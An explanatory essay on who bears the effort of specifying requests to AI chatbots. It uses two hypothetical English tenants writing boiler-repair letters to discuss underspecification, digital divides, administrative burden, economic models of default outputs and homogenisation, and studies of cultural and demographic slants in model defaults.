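# Who bears the cost of telling AI systems what they want

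## What does it take to tell an AI system what you want?

People instruct AI systems such as chatbots in ordinary language, and the text, speech or files they provide are called a prompt. Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast amount of text and replies to prompts. Nearly anyone can write a prompt, but getting the intended result takes work, and people differ in how much of that work they can do or afford. Specification effort is everything a person does to communicate what they want to an AI system: learning how to ask, wording the request, supplying facts, correcting, and checking the result. Specification cost is the time, attention and money that person spends on this effort. Developers, employers and governments can take over parts of the effort, so who does the work is partly a matter of choice.

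Two hypothetical private tenants in England, Helen and Owen, have boilers that fail in the same week of January, and both ask a chatbot for a letter to the landlord. Helen gives the date her boiler stopped and the dates of her two texts to the landlord, and mentions that section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 makes landlords responsible for boilers. She wants a repair within the week, electric heaters until then, and a firm but friendly tone, because she hopes to stay in the flat for years. Owen types "letter to landlord boiler broken". Both get a fluent page within seconds.

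### The parts of the effort

Helen did most of her work before she typed anything, by turning a wish to be warm into particular demands. This is harder than it looks. Interface designers have traditionally worried about two other difficulties, figuring out how to make a system do what one wants (the gulf of execution) and making sense of what it did (the gulf of evaluation). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces both to Norman's work of 1988. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users don't have to hunt for the right button, but create a new problem that comes earlier. A word processor's menus show what it can do, whereas a chatbot accepts any request, so its user must think of a task it can perform, work out how to instruct it, and have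 some idea of what a good answer would contain. In the paper's example, "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce something bland, because the prompt leaves out that Taylor is a best friend, is retiring, and plays golf.

Owen could have written only five words for several reasons. He may never have learned that dates and legal details improve a letter, or that he could first ask the chatbot what his rights are. He may also not know what to want. Shelter's *Heating, hot water and power problems*, a guide from an English housing charity, lists things a tenant can request, including electric heaters and a rent reduction if the heaters raise the energy bill. A tenant who doesn't know he can request these won't ask for them, however well he writes. Or Owen may know exactly what he wants but struggle to put it into words.

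Telling an AI system what you want can also require facts that skill at phrasing can't supply. Shelter's *Repairs under section 11* explains that a landlord is not normally liable for a repair until he knows about the problem, and a text message is enough to tell him. Helen's dates therefore establish when her landlord's delay began, and she had to scroll back through her phone to find them.

Once the chatbot produces a draft, the user has to correct and check it. Going back and forth can make up for a poor first prompt, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that this guesswork is inefficient for longer texts and can settle on a version that is better only than similar ones. People also fixate on the first example they see. Checking is even harder, because a mistake can sound like something a well-informed tenant would write. Suppose Owen's letter demands a repair within 24 hours and threatens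 to withhold rent. The 24-hour duty applies to social landlords facing an emergency hazard. A private landlord has a "reasonable time", which no statute defines and which depends partly on the season. Shelter says that a tenant who withholds rent gives the landlord grounds to start possession proceedings. The law also changes. On 1 May 2026 most assured shorthold tenancies in the private sector became assured tenancies, and landlords cannot serve assured tenants with a section 21 eviction notice. A chatbot that relies on older text could still warn Owen that complaining puts his home at risk.

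To catch any of this, Owen needs domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the task's subject. Prompting skill, the ability to get the result he wants by instructing and correcting the system, will not give him that knowledge. A housing adviser has domain expertise even if she has never opened a chatbot, while a programmer may be skilled at prompting without ever having read a tenancy agreement.

A plain letter like Owen's, reporting a dead boiler, is enough to give notice of disrepair. Notice needs no special form and only has to contain enough to make a reasonable person enquire. If his landlord is decent, spending an extra quarter of an hour, as Helen did, might have made no difference for Owen. Economists treat the decision as a trade-off between the effort of saying more and the fidelity error, which is the distance between what the system produces and what the user wanted. Owen cannot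 easily tell how large that error is.

### Why no request is complete

Helen's prompt has gaps too. She did not mention length, whether to send a copy to the council, or what should happen if the landlord offers a plumber on a day she works. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The chatbot has to fill such gaps itself, because any letter has a tone and a length and either sets a deadline or does not. Default output is what the system produces when it is told nothing about the particular user's preferences, and Owen's letter is almost entirely default output.

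Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance, but nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They were writing about reward functions, the numerical scores by which designers tell some AI systems what to pursue, and concluded that misspecifying these is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A prompt is a more ordinary kind of instruction, but their reasons for incompleteness largely apply to it too.

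| Why contracts stay incomplete | The same gap in a tenant's prompt |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Helen does not foresee the plumber who can only come on a working day |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Owen has two minutes left of his lunch break |
| Some things resist exact description | "Firm but friendly" has no precise meaning |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | Helen expects to adjust the tone once she sees a draft |
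| The parties expect someone else to fill the gap | Owen assumes that the chatbot will get the law right |
| One side keeps information to itself | Helen does not mention that she once paid the rent late |

Several of these reasons are good. A short first prompt makes sense for someone who can easily correct the draft, just as it can make sense to sign a loose contract and settle the details once the parties know more.

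Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom outside the contract help fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room under a contract that pays per box and does not mention a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law and custom have added an implied term, and she expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she ignores it. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalised for breakage knocks the vase over. Helen and Owen already benefit from an implied term of this kind. Section 11 puts the landlord's duty to repair the boiler into most tenancy agreements whether or not anyone wrote it down, and Shelter notes that a landlord cannot remove that duty through the wording of the agreement. Parliament specified the duty once, so most tenants never have to think about it, though lodgers do because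 section 11 does not cover them.

The origin of the default in a chatbot's letter is less settled. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) lists what a reader uses to supply a missing contract term: the text of the deal, the pattern of other deals, the law's defaults, and the reader's prior views about what the term ought to be. Applied to prompts, the list explains much of the difference between Helen's letter and Owen's. Helen's details help even on points she never raised, since someone who hopes to stay for years probably does not want a threat of court in the first paragraph. Owen supplied almost no text, so his letter comes from the pattern of other people's letters and whatever preferences the developer trained into the system. That letter will suit him if he wants what most letter-writers want.

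The analogy fails in one important way, because the worker who breaks the vase bears some of the loss, which is partly why she steers around it, while the chatbot bears none when Owen's letter goes wrong. Owen may not even discover the fault, whereas a gap in a contract tends to surface in a dispute, where both parties have reason to point it out. *What Prompts Don't Say* argues that underspecification matters less for ordinary users than for developers, because a user's prompt is usually a one-off and succeeds once it yields one satisfactory response. That is fair for a birthday poem, but less reassuring when the user can't tell whether a plausible response is satisfactory.

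### Three levels of digital divide

Researchers were studying unequal use of technology long before chatbots. The term "digital divide" arose in the United States in the mid-1990s. Van Dijk's 2017 encyclopedia entry, *Digital Divide*, recounts that the first studies looked at physical access, comparing who had a computer and a connection by income, education, age, sex and race. For Helen and Owen, this first level of the divide covers having a phone, a data plan and perhaps a subscription to a better model.

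*Second-Level Digital Divide* (Hargittai, 2002) shifted the focus to internet users' skill. In 2001, Hargittai recruited a random sample of 54 internet users from a county in New Jersey and watched them look for five things online: local cultural events, music to listen to, a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art made by children. She set no time limit and encouraged people to keep trying. Half of them found all five, the quickest in two and a half minutes and the slowest in about thirty. Only 61 percent found the comparison of candidates. Younger and more experienced users did better, while men and women hardly differed. The sample was small, and better educated than internet users in general, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Her method matters more here, because counting only who succeeded would have hidden much of the inequality, which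 lay in how long people took. Two people who both get a usable letter from an AI system may likewise have spent very different amounts of time on it.

In later work, Van Dijk separates medium-related skills, such as operating a browser, from content-related skills, such as finding information and communicating. Younger people do better at medium-related skills, while middle-aged and older people do better at content-related skills, provided they can operate the medium well enough. This split resembles the one between prompting skill and domain expertise, though content-related skill is broader than knowing a subject. The age difference is a reason to doubt that AI will always serve young people best. Van Dijk also reports that men rated their own digital skills higher than women did in questionnaires, but performance tests found no difference, so any survey that asks people how good they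 are at using AI calls for caution.

The third level is inequality in the tangible outcomes of being online, which Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) named in *The third-level digital divide*. Van Dijk describes a Dutch survey that asked people whether the internet had helped them to find a job, buy more cheaply or get better public services. Young and highly educated people benefited more than older and less educated people. For the tenants, the outcome is a working boiler, which even a perfect letter does not guarantee. If the landlord ignores the letter, a tenant with savings can pay for the repair and try to claim the money back. A court claim may need expert reports, which Shelter describes as very expensive. Two tenants with identical letters could therefore get different results because one has more money, and better prompting would not change that.

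### The burden, and who can carry it

Hargittai and van Dijk compare users with one another. Research on administrative burden, the experience of dealing with the state as onerous, also looks at whoever designed the process. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, distinguish learning costs (finding out that a service exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and effort that paperwork and documentation take) and psychological costs (the emotional side of the encounter). In Owen's case, discovering what a chatbot can do with a date is close to a learning cost, and the effort of then finding the date is close to a compliance cost. Psychological costs are easy to miss when counting only time and money. Someone ashamed of their spelling, or tired of rephrasing, may accept the default letter or give up.

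Small burdens can have large effects. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, cite a survey in which 43 percent of people eligible for a large American tax credit for workers did not know it existed. Reminders from the tax authority raised claims by 41 percent among people who had at first not claimed. They also argue that the split of burden between state and citizen is often a deliberate political choice. Their example is Wisconsin, where, under three governors, the effort of getting Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, rose and fell with each governor's philosophy. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, call such burdens both a source and a consequence of inequality, because people with few resources manage them worst and then lose the benefit that would have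 helped.

The comparison has limits. Owen can switch to another chatbot, but taxpayers have no such choice with a tax authority. Also, filling in a form twice helps nobody, whereas much of the effort of telling an AI system what you want gives it information it needs. If Helen never mentions that she wants to stay on good terms with her landlord, even a well-designed system can't include that in the letter. Still, both cases raise the question of who does the work, which need not be the user.

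Developers can tell a system some of what users want in advance, because many chatbots run on instructions that a developer has written for a particular service. The developer of a housing-advice chatbot, for example, could add a rule that the system must establish whether the landlord is private or social before it names a deadline. That one sentence would spare thousands of tenants the 24-hour mistake. But developers also leave gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* describes a travel assistant whose instructions cover task, tone and avoiding transactions, but not whether to remind travellers about visas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls for tools that make it easier for people to guide a model, and for models that understand people better.

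Employers can pay for training, supply tested prompts and allow time for practice. Van Dijk observes that schools and workplaces make people use digital media and that colleagues teach one another, which leaves out retired and unemployed people. People can also get help outside work from a relative, a union or an advice centre. Moynihan and colleagues report that unions and tax preparers raise the take-up of benefits by giving people the relevant information directly. But helping takes time, so the burden shifts to the helper, and not everyone has someone to ask.

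Government is the remaining party that could take on the burden. Herd and Moynihan (2020), in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19*, argued for shifting burdens from individuals to government, and pointed to Social Security, the American public pension, as a programme that requires little of its recipients. Nearly everyone eligible for it receives it, while Moynihan and colleagues put take-up of unemployment insurance at between 30 and 60 percent. Governments could pay for AI training, for advisers who sit beside people as they write, or for public chatbots with careful defaults. Hargittai argued similarly in 2002 that internet policy had to fund training and support as well as connections. Public provision works best where people's needs are alike, as with the duty to mend a boiler. Helen would still have to explain why she wants a friendly letter, because a rule written for every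 tenant cannot include her reasons.

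## Why do people with unusual wishes pay more?

The further Helen's wishes are from the letter the chatbot would have written anyway, the more she has to explain. A tenant who is happy with a polite, fairly firm page can just type Owen's five words, but one who wants something rarer must describe it or go without. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents an economic model of this choice, which can be used to work out who explains, who settles for the default, who gives up on AI, and what each of them loses.

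### How the model works

The model represents a person's wish as a single number. For a tenant's letter, the number could stand for friendliness, with 0 for the tone the average tenant wants, positive numbers for friendlier tones and negative numbers for harsher ones. Wishes across the population follow a bell curve, so most people are near the average and few are far from it. Training has given the AI system an accurate picture of this curve, but it starts with no information about the person typing.

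In the model, a person sends a message that equals her true wish plus a random error. She can make the error smaller on average by spending more effort, such as writing a longer prompt or going through several rounds of correction. The system then combines the message with its information about the population using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate when new information arrives. The output is a weighted average of the message and what the average person wants, with more weight on the message the more precise it is. A vague message therefore leaves the output close to the population average, and someone who sends no information receives exactly that average, which is the model's default output.

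A user of the AI bears two costs. The first is the fidelity error, measured here as the expected squared distance between the output and what she wants, so an output twice as far off counts four times as much. The second is the communication cost, which rises with the amount of information in her message, meaning how far the message narrows down where her preferences lie in the population. An exact description would have infinite cost, so nobody who uses the AI gets precisely what they want unless they wanted the default.

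The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how heavily the effort of communicating is weighted relative to the fidelity error. It is high when explaining is slow or difficult, or when a person doesn't much care about an exact match. The model doesn't distinguish between these two cases, although the difference matters a great deal for fairness.

Her last option is to do the task herself. She then gets exactly what she wants, at a fixed cost that is the same for everyone in the main version of the model.

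People who sensibly weigh the effort of explaining against getting a mismatched result fall into up to three groups. People with common wishes accept the default, because removing a small mismatch isn't worth writing a longer prompt. People with less common wishes explain what they want, and they explain more the further their wishes are from the average. People with the rarest wishes work without AI, because describing the result would take more effort than producing it.

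Total loss never falls as wishes become more unusual, but the fidelity error rises and then drops. It rises among people who accept the default, then drops because people with rarer wishes find the default unacceptable and explain what they want. The output is therefore furthest from what was wanted for people with moderately unusual wishes, who find the default only just good enough to keep.

### A worked example

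Suppose the average wish is 0 and the spread (the standard deviation) is 1, so that about two thirds of people lie between −1 and 1. Let θ (theta) be one person's wish, and let r be the weight the AI puts on the population average when it produces her output. By the formula of Castro and colleagues, her loss is

r(1 − r) + r²θ² − (λ/2) ln r

The first term is the error from the vagueness of her message. The middle term is the error from being pulled towards the average, which is larger for people further from it. Together they make up the fidelity error. The last term is the communication cost, which is zero when r is 1 (she has said nothing) and grows without limit as r approaches 0. She chooses r by choosing how precisely to write.

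Suppose Helen wants a letter noticeably friendlier than average, so her θ is 1, and her λ is 0.2. The first two terms then add up to r, and the loss is smallest when r equals λ/2. So she writes enough to bring the weight on the average down to 0.1. Her fidelity error is 0.10 and her communication cost is about 0.23, for a total loss of about 0.33.

Now suppose Owen wants the same letter as Helen but has a λ of 2, because he types slowly or is unsure how to describe a tone. His best choice is r = 1, which means he sends nothing about tone, takes the default and loses 1, three times as much as Helen. If both wanted the average letter, θ would be 0, and both would take the default and lose nothing.

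The main model gives everyone the same λ, so this comparison is an illustration using the formula, not a finding of the paper. If we ignore the option of working alone, the same calculation gives the following losses for other wishes.

| Distance of the wish from the average | Total loss, λ = 0.2 | Fidelity error, λ = 0.2 | Total loss, λ = 2 | Fidelity error, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
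| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.77 | 0.67 |

A tenfold increase in λ doesn't affect people at 0 or 0.5, who take the default either way, but it triples the loss at 1 and multiplies it by five at 2. Difficulty in explaining hurts only people who have something to explain, and those with more to explain lose more. The fidelity columns show that people in between end up furthest from their wishes. The worst match goes to the person at 0.5 when λ is 0.2, and to the person at 1 when λ is 2.

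If everyone had a λ of 0.2, about 43 percent of the population would take the default. At 2, about 68 percent would. (The units are squared distances on an invented scale, so it would be a mistake to read "three times the loss" as three times the misery.)

The option of working alone limits these losses. If writing the letter unaided means a loss of 1.5, a person at 2 with a λ of 2 stops using the AI and loses 1.5 instead of 1.77. This option protects people much less if they find writing hard, and they may also be the people who find prompts hard.

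Castro and colleagues briefly let λ differ between people, in a simulation where the people with the most unusual wishes find explaining easiest, as might be true of artists with strong views and long practice. They don't simulate people with unusual wishes who find explaining hard (the bottom right of the table), and they leave a full treatment of differing skill at prompting to later work.

### When many people settle

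When one person accepts a blander letter, hardly anyone else is affected. When many people do, their outputs grow more alike, which economists and computer scientists call homogenisation. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, what people produce varies less than what they want, and that the variety in what they produce shrinks further as λ rises. This happens even though the AI in their model has perfect information about the population and makes the best possible guess from each message. If people can also work alone, a very high λ restores some variety, because those with the rarest wishes stop using the AI and produce exactly what they want.

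The process can reinforce itself, in what the paper calls a "death spiral". If developers train the next system on what people produced with the last one, the new system will underestimate how much people's wishes vary. People with unusual wishes must then explain more to get the same result, so more of them settle for something other than what they wanted.

The long-run outcome depends on the people with the rarest wishes. If wishes have an outer limit, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If someone always wants something further out, a few people keep explaining what they want and outputs never become fully identical in finite time, though variety may still shrink towards zero. For a bell curve of wishes, the authors believe variety does shrink towards zero but have not proved it. When people can opt out and work alone, variety stays above a fixed floor and, in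 some simulations, falls and recovers in cycles.

Their simulations also suggest that a small amount of data can preserve much of the variety in a system's outputs if it comes from people with unusual wishes. When people's wishes had a variance of 1, adding material from the most unusual 1 percent of people to each round of training kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with 0.05 when the material came from the most typical 50 percent. Typical material helped less because it mostly repeats what the system already produces.

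The spiral is less certain than the single-round result. In the basic loop, each new system learns only from the latest outputs, but developers can keep their older data. The paper cites research in which models avoided collapse because AI-generated data was added to the original human data instead of replacing it.

### When the AI has the wrong picture of people

Developers filter training data, and small groups of raters teach a model which answers to prefer, so the model may represent the population inaccurately. Castro and colleagues examine two kinds of inaccuracy.

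A censoring bias makes the system's picture of the population too narrow, leaving out rare wishes. Helen's message left the average with a weight of 0.1. If the system's picture were half as wide as the real population, the same message would leave the average with a weight of about 0.31, and she would have to write more to bring it back down to 0.1. People with common wishes gain almost nothing from this bias, because most of them would have taken the default anyway. When everyone uses the AI, the average loss can fall if training slightly over-represents unusual wishes. The paper acknowledges that censoring can prevent dangerous or illegal uses, a benefit its measure ignores.

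A directional bias shifts the AI's default. For example, when a left-leaning journalist uses an AI that leans slightly to the right, she must communicate more to get an article that fits her views, while a right-leaning colleague can communicate less. A small shift barely changes the average loss across the population, because the people it favours gain about as much as the others lose. Anyone who looked only at average satisfaction would miss the shift, even though it still affects what people publish.

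Directional bias also changes who counts as unusual. A person's effort depends on how far her wishes are from the default, so even someone who wants what most people want has to put in extra effort if the default is different.

### Where the model is too simple

The model fits a confident professional better than it fits Owen. It assumes that people know what they want, know what the AI would produce unprompted, and can predict how large the error will be. Owen can't do any of these reliably. If he underestimates how far the default is from his needs, he will explain too little even by his own standards. The model also assumes that every output works and that only taste is at stake, so it doesn't cover a letter that demands a repair within 24 hours when the law doesn't require one. It also treats tastes as fixed, although a person who reads enough bland letters might come to want one.

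Treating a wish as one-dimensional hides another burden. The same forces probably act on each feature of a wish separately, but features tend to change together. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked language models to change how difficult a text was to read without mentioning its formality, and found that even strong models changed the formality too. Newer and larger models were barely better at the time. The problem is worst for requests that go against the usual pairing. Someone who wants plain words in a formal tone may have to ask for both and then check that one has not undone the other, even though neither wish is rare on its own.

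The model also assumes that the AI gives every message the weight it deserves, but real systems may give it less. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reviews research on role-play and on language models' values, and concludes that when a user's intent conflicts with the model's trained habit of answering as an educated, accommodating assistant, the habit often wins. In such cases, a longer prompt helps less than the formula predicts. All of these simplifications except the assumption of fixed tastes make the model too optimistic about people whose wishes are far from the default.

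### Whose wishes lie near the default?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, participants picked their favourite of four answers. The researchers prepared three of the answers to express different values, and a language model wrote the fourth without special instructions. For example, if someone wrote about struggling with a loss, one answer might offer the support of faith and another might offer the thought that healing takes time.

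The values came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales and centred roughly on the balanced answers. The researchers put the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which held only 41 percent of the people's scores. So the default sits to one side, and many people with middling values are some way from it. The basic model of Castro and colleagues instead puts the default at the average, with unusual people scattered around it.

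The 41 percent is the share of individuals whose scores fell within the range the models covered. The main analysis excluded cases where a participant chose the model-written answer. The other 59 percent didn't necessarily dislike what they got, since a person can prefer a more traditional reply and still find the secular one perfectly usable. The result shows how far people's preferences were from the default, but it doesn't measure the effort needed to close that distance.

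The models could produce answers reflecting the missing values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional one. When they asked a single model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent, although the request named no particular value. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably have this effect. Users who want a traditional answer can therefore often get one by asking, but users who want a secular answer don't have to ask.

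The slant also affects how developers learn what people like. They commonly show people several model-written answers and train on their choices. If every answer is secular, nobody can register a preference for a religious one, so the training data is in effect censored even though nobody set out to censor it. In experiments, training on ordinary sets of answers changed models' values little, while training on deliberately varied sets moved them towards whichever values the experimenters had selected.

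Comparisons between countries show a similar pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of five OpenAI models against national surveys, in which the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but not for the rest. More recent systems seem to hold the relevant knowledge. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the values of 40 countries and found that they place societies well but track changes over time badly. However, a model that knows what Brazilians value on average may not use that knowledge when a Brazilian asks for help without giving her nationality.

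Models also match some groups within a country better than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 freely downloadable models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared the ratings with more than 43,000 judgments from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were recorded. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. They matched men and women equally well. Among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the match was closer for White raters than for Black raters. The average gap was modest, equivalent to shifting about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale, but it appeared on all three tasks.

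The researchers then tried telling the model whose perspective to adopt, which takes almost no effort. This improved the match for every group in models without instruction training. In instruction-trained models, it slightly improved the match for White people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women, most of all in judgments of offensiveness.

The details suggest that the models were following a stereotype. Black raters found texts somewhat more offensive than the average rater did, but the label "Black" shifted the models' ratings by about one and a half times the real difference. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the label "woman" raised the models' ratings. In the model of Castro and colleagues, a short, rough message is a reasonable way to save effort. Here the short message moved the output further from the views of some of the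 people it described, so they would need a longer one. The models were fairly small by current standards, and rating a text isn't the same as writing one for somebody, so the finding may not apply to the best chatbots.

Not every test finds a strong slant. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on legal questions about what counts as reasonable, and found that a clear lean towards one demographic group on a particular question was relatively rare. Small, systematic differences appeared only in the pooled answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models' answers tend to be closer to Western values and left-leaning opinions, and to vary less than people's. It also warns that many conclusions, including reassuring ones, rest on tests covering a narrow range of people. There is good evidence that defaults fit some people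 better than others, but much less evidence about how much this matters for an ordinary task such as writing a letter.

### An experiment with Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied people writing with and without AI suggestions. They recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 participants to see suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with one key or ignore by typing on. The others wrote without suggestions.

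The system's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. The first celebrity it suggested to an Indian writer never matched the one the writer finally chose. The suggestions adapted once the text contained Indian details, so Indian writers could get useful ones by writing more of the content themselves.

The Indian writers were apparently no worse off than the Americans in total time saved. Suggestions cut the average time per piece from 278 to 180 seconds for Indian writers and from 232 to 161 for Americans, and the difference between the two savings was not statistically significant. The paper bases its claim that Americans gained more on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. People who accept many suggestions almost automatically score low on this measure, and the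 paper only partly corrects for this by excluding pieces with more than seven accepted suggestions.

Indian writers also edited suggestions in a slightly larger share of their pieces, 63.5 percent compared with 59.4 percent. The paper calls this gap significant, but its test treats 100 random resamples of the same pieces as separate observations. Results varied by four to five percentage points between resamples, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

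The stronger finding is that about 53 percent of the text in the Indian writers' pieces came from the system, against 42 percent for the Americans. The basic model predicts the opposite, that people further from the default will explain more and accept less. A higher λ could account for the difference. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that ready-made phrases appeal more to people writing in a second language, and some writers may also have trusted the system more. The experiment can't separate these causes.

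Indian and American pieces were more alike when written with suggestions. Their average computed similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means the same, and Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing more than American writing moved towards Indian. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time on unaided pieces and 83.5 percent on assisted ones. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, even though these emails didn't mention food or festivals that could reveal the writer's country. Grammar correction didn't explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

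Answers to the same request resemble each other whoever writes them, so studies should compare assisted with unaided writing on the same topic. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the paper used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They still found some excess similarity with a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare assisted writing with what people write on the same topic without AI.

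One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without AI suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations". Nothing in the second piece is false, and someone in a hurry might gladly accept it. These examples come from a small study of one system from 2024, and its Indian participants may have been more familiar with American culture than most Indians.

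The design also let writers explain themselves only by continuing to type. With a chatbot, they could describe the festival first, but they would have to know that doing so would change the result.

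## How much does skill at asking change the result?

Part of prompting skill is knowing that a fuller description will change the result, and early research found that people struggled to acquire this skill. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), researchers watched ten people try to build a tutorial chatbot by giving plain English instructions to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. According to *Community Perspective*, an interview with co-author Qian Yang by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the participants tried ideas as they thought of them but made little systematic progress. They also treated the model like a person. Saying "be succinct" three times made short answers more likely, but participants were reluctant to repeat themselves because it felt impolite, even after the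 researchers had told them that repetition helped.

Ten people are too few to show how much skill changes the result. Having to say everything three times was a quirk of the models at the time. It is harder to say whether better models make skill less important, since they could help unskilled people most or mainly help people who know how to use them.

### Skill, effort and a better model

Castro and colleagues left differences in prompting skill to later work. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, put them into a simple formula for the quality of a result:

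Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the capacity of the AI model (not a person's wish, as in the earlier formula), s is the user's skill at prompting, and x is the effort she spends on writing and refining prompts. Capacity and skill are numbers between 0 and 1. Quality is 0 if she makes no effort and rises towards 1, a perfect result, as she makes more, though each unit of effort adds less than the last. Because the formula multiplies the three quantities, the first unit of effort improves quality more for a skilled user, or with a better model.

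Each unit of effort costs the user k, so she chooses the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible. Her best choice is x = ln(θs/k)/(θs), which gives a quality of

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

as long as θs is greater than k. If it is smaller, even the first unit of effort costs more than it brings, and she does best not to bother.

Suppose k is 0.1, Helen's skill is 1, Owen's is 0.4, and a new model doubles the capacity from 0.5 to 1.

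| | Old model (θ = 0.5) | New model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's quality | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Owen's quality | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Helen's effort | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Owen's effort | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Helen's quality minus the cost of her effort | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Owen's quality minus the cost of his effort | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The gap in quality halves, from 0.30 to 0.15, because Helen's letter was already close to perfect, while Owen's had plenty of room to improve. Jahani and colleagues prove that, with this formula, a better model always narrows the gap between more and less skilled users.

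The rows on effort show that Helen takes part of the benefit by working less, while Owen works as hard as before. With effort subtracted, the new model narrows the gap between them by less than a fifth. Comparing only the finished letters would greatly overstate how much the model reduced inequality.

The preprint of December 2025 states that a better model makes more effort worthwhile. By its formula, this is true only while θs is below e·k, or about 2.7 times k. Above that threshold, a better model lets people reach their best result with less work. With k at 0.1, the threshold is 0.27. Helen is above it with both models. Owen starts below it at 0.2 and ends above it at 0.4, so his best effort rises and then falls back to its starting level as capacity grows. The researchers also assume that k is close to zero, which would put nearly everyone above the threshold. The journal version of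 *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* says only that effort "may change". In this formula, a better model reduces the best effort for people who already find asking easy and raises it for those for whom asking was barely worthwhile.

All of this depends on the shape of the formula, which the researchers call illustrative. The formula also assumes that more effort always helps and that users can tell how much is enough.

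### Copying a picture and designing a logo

The researchers then ran two online experiments to see how people respond to a better model, with 3,750 participants in the final samples. In December 2023, participants tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. In mid-2025, a second group designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote prompts. Participants had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The generators didn't retain earlier prompts, so each prompt had to be complete.

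People using DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were about a quarter longer. The extra words seem to have added detail, because nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the long prompts as of the short ones. Nobody had told participants to write more, and they didn't know which model they had.

Better images could have come from the new model or from the longer prompts. To separate the two effects, Jahani and colleagues reran prompts on the other model. People who wrote for DALL-E 2 had never seen what DALL-E 3 could do, so any improvement when their prompts were run on DALL-E 3 came from the model alone. The rest of the gain came from people adapting their prompts.

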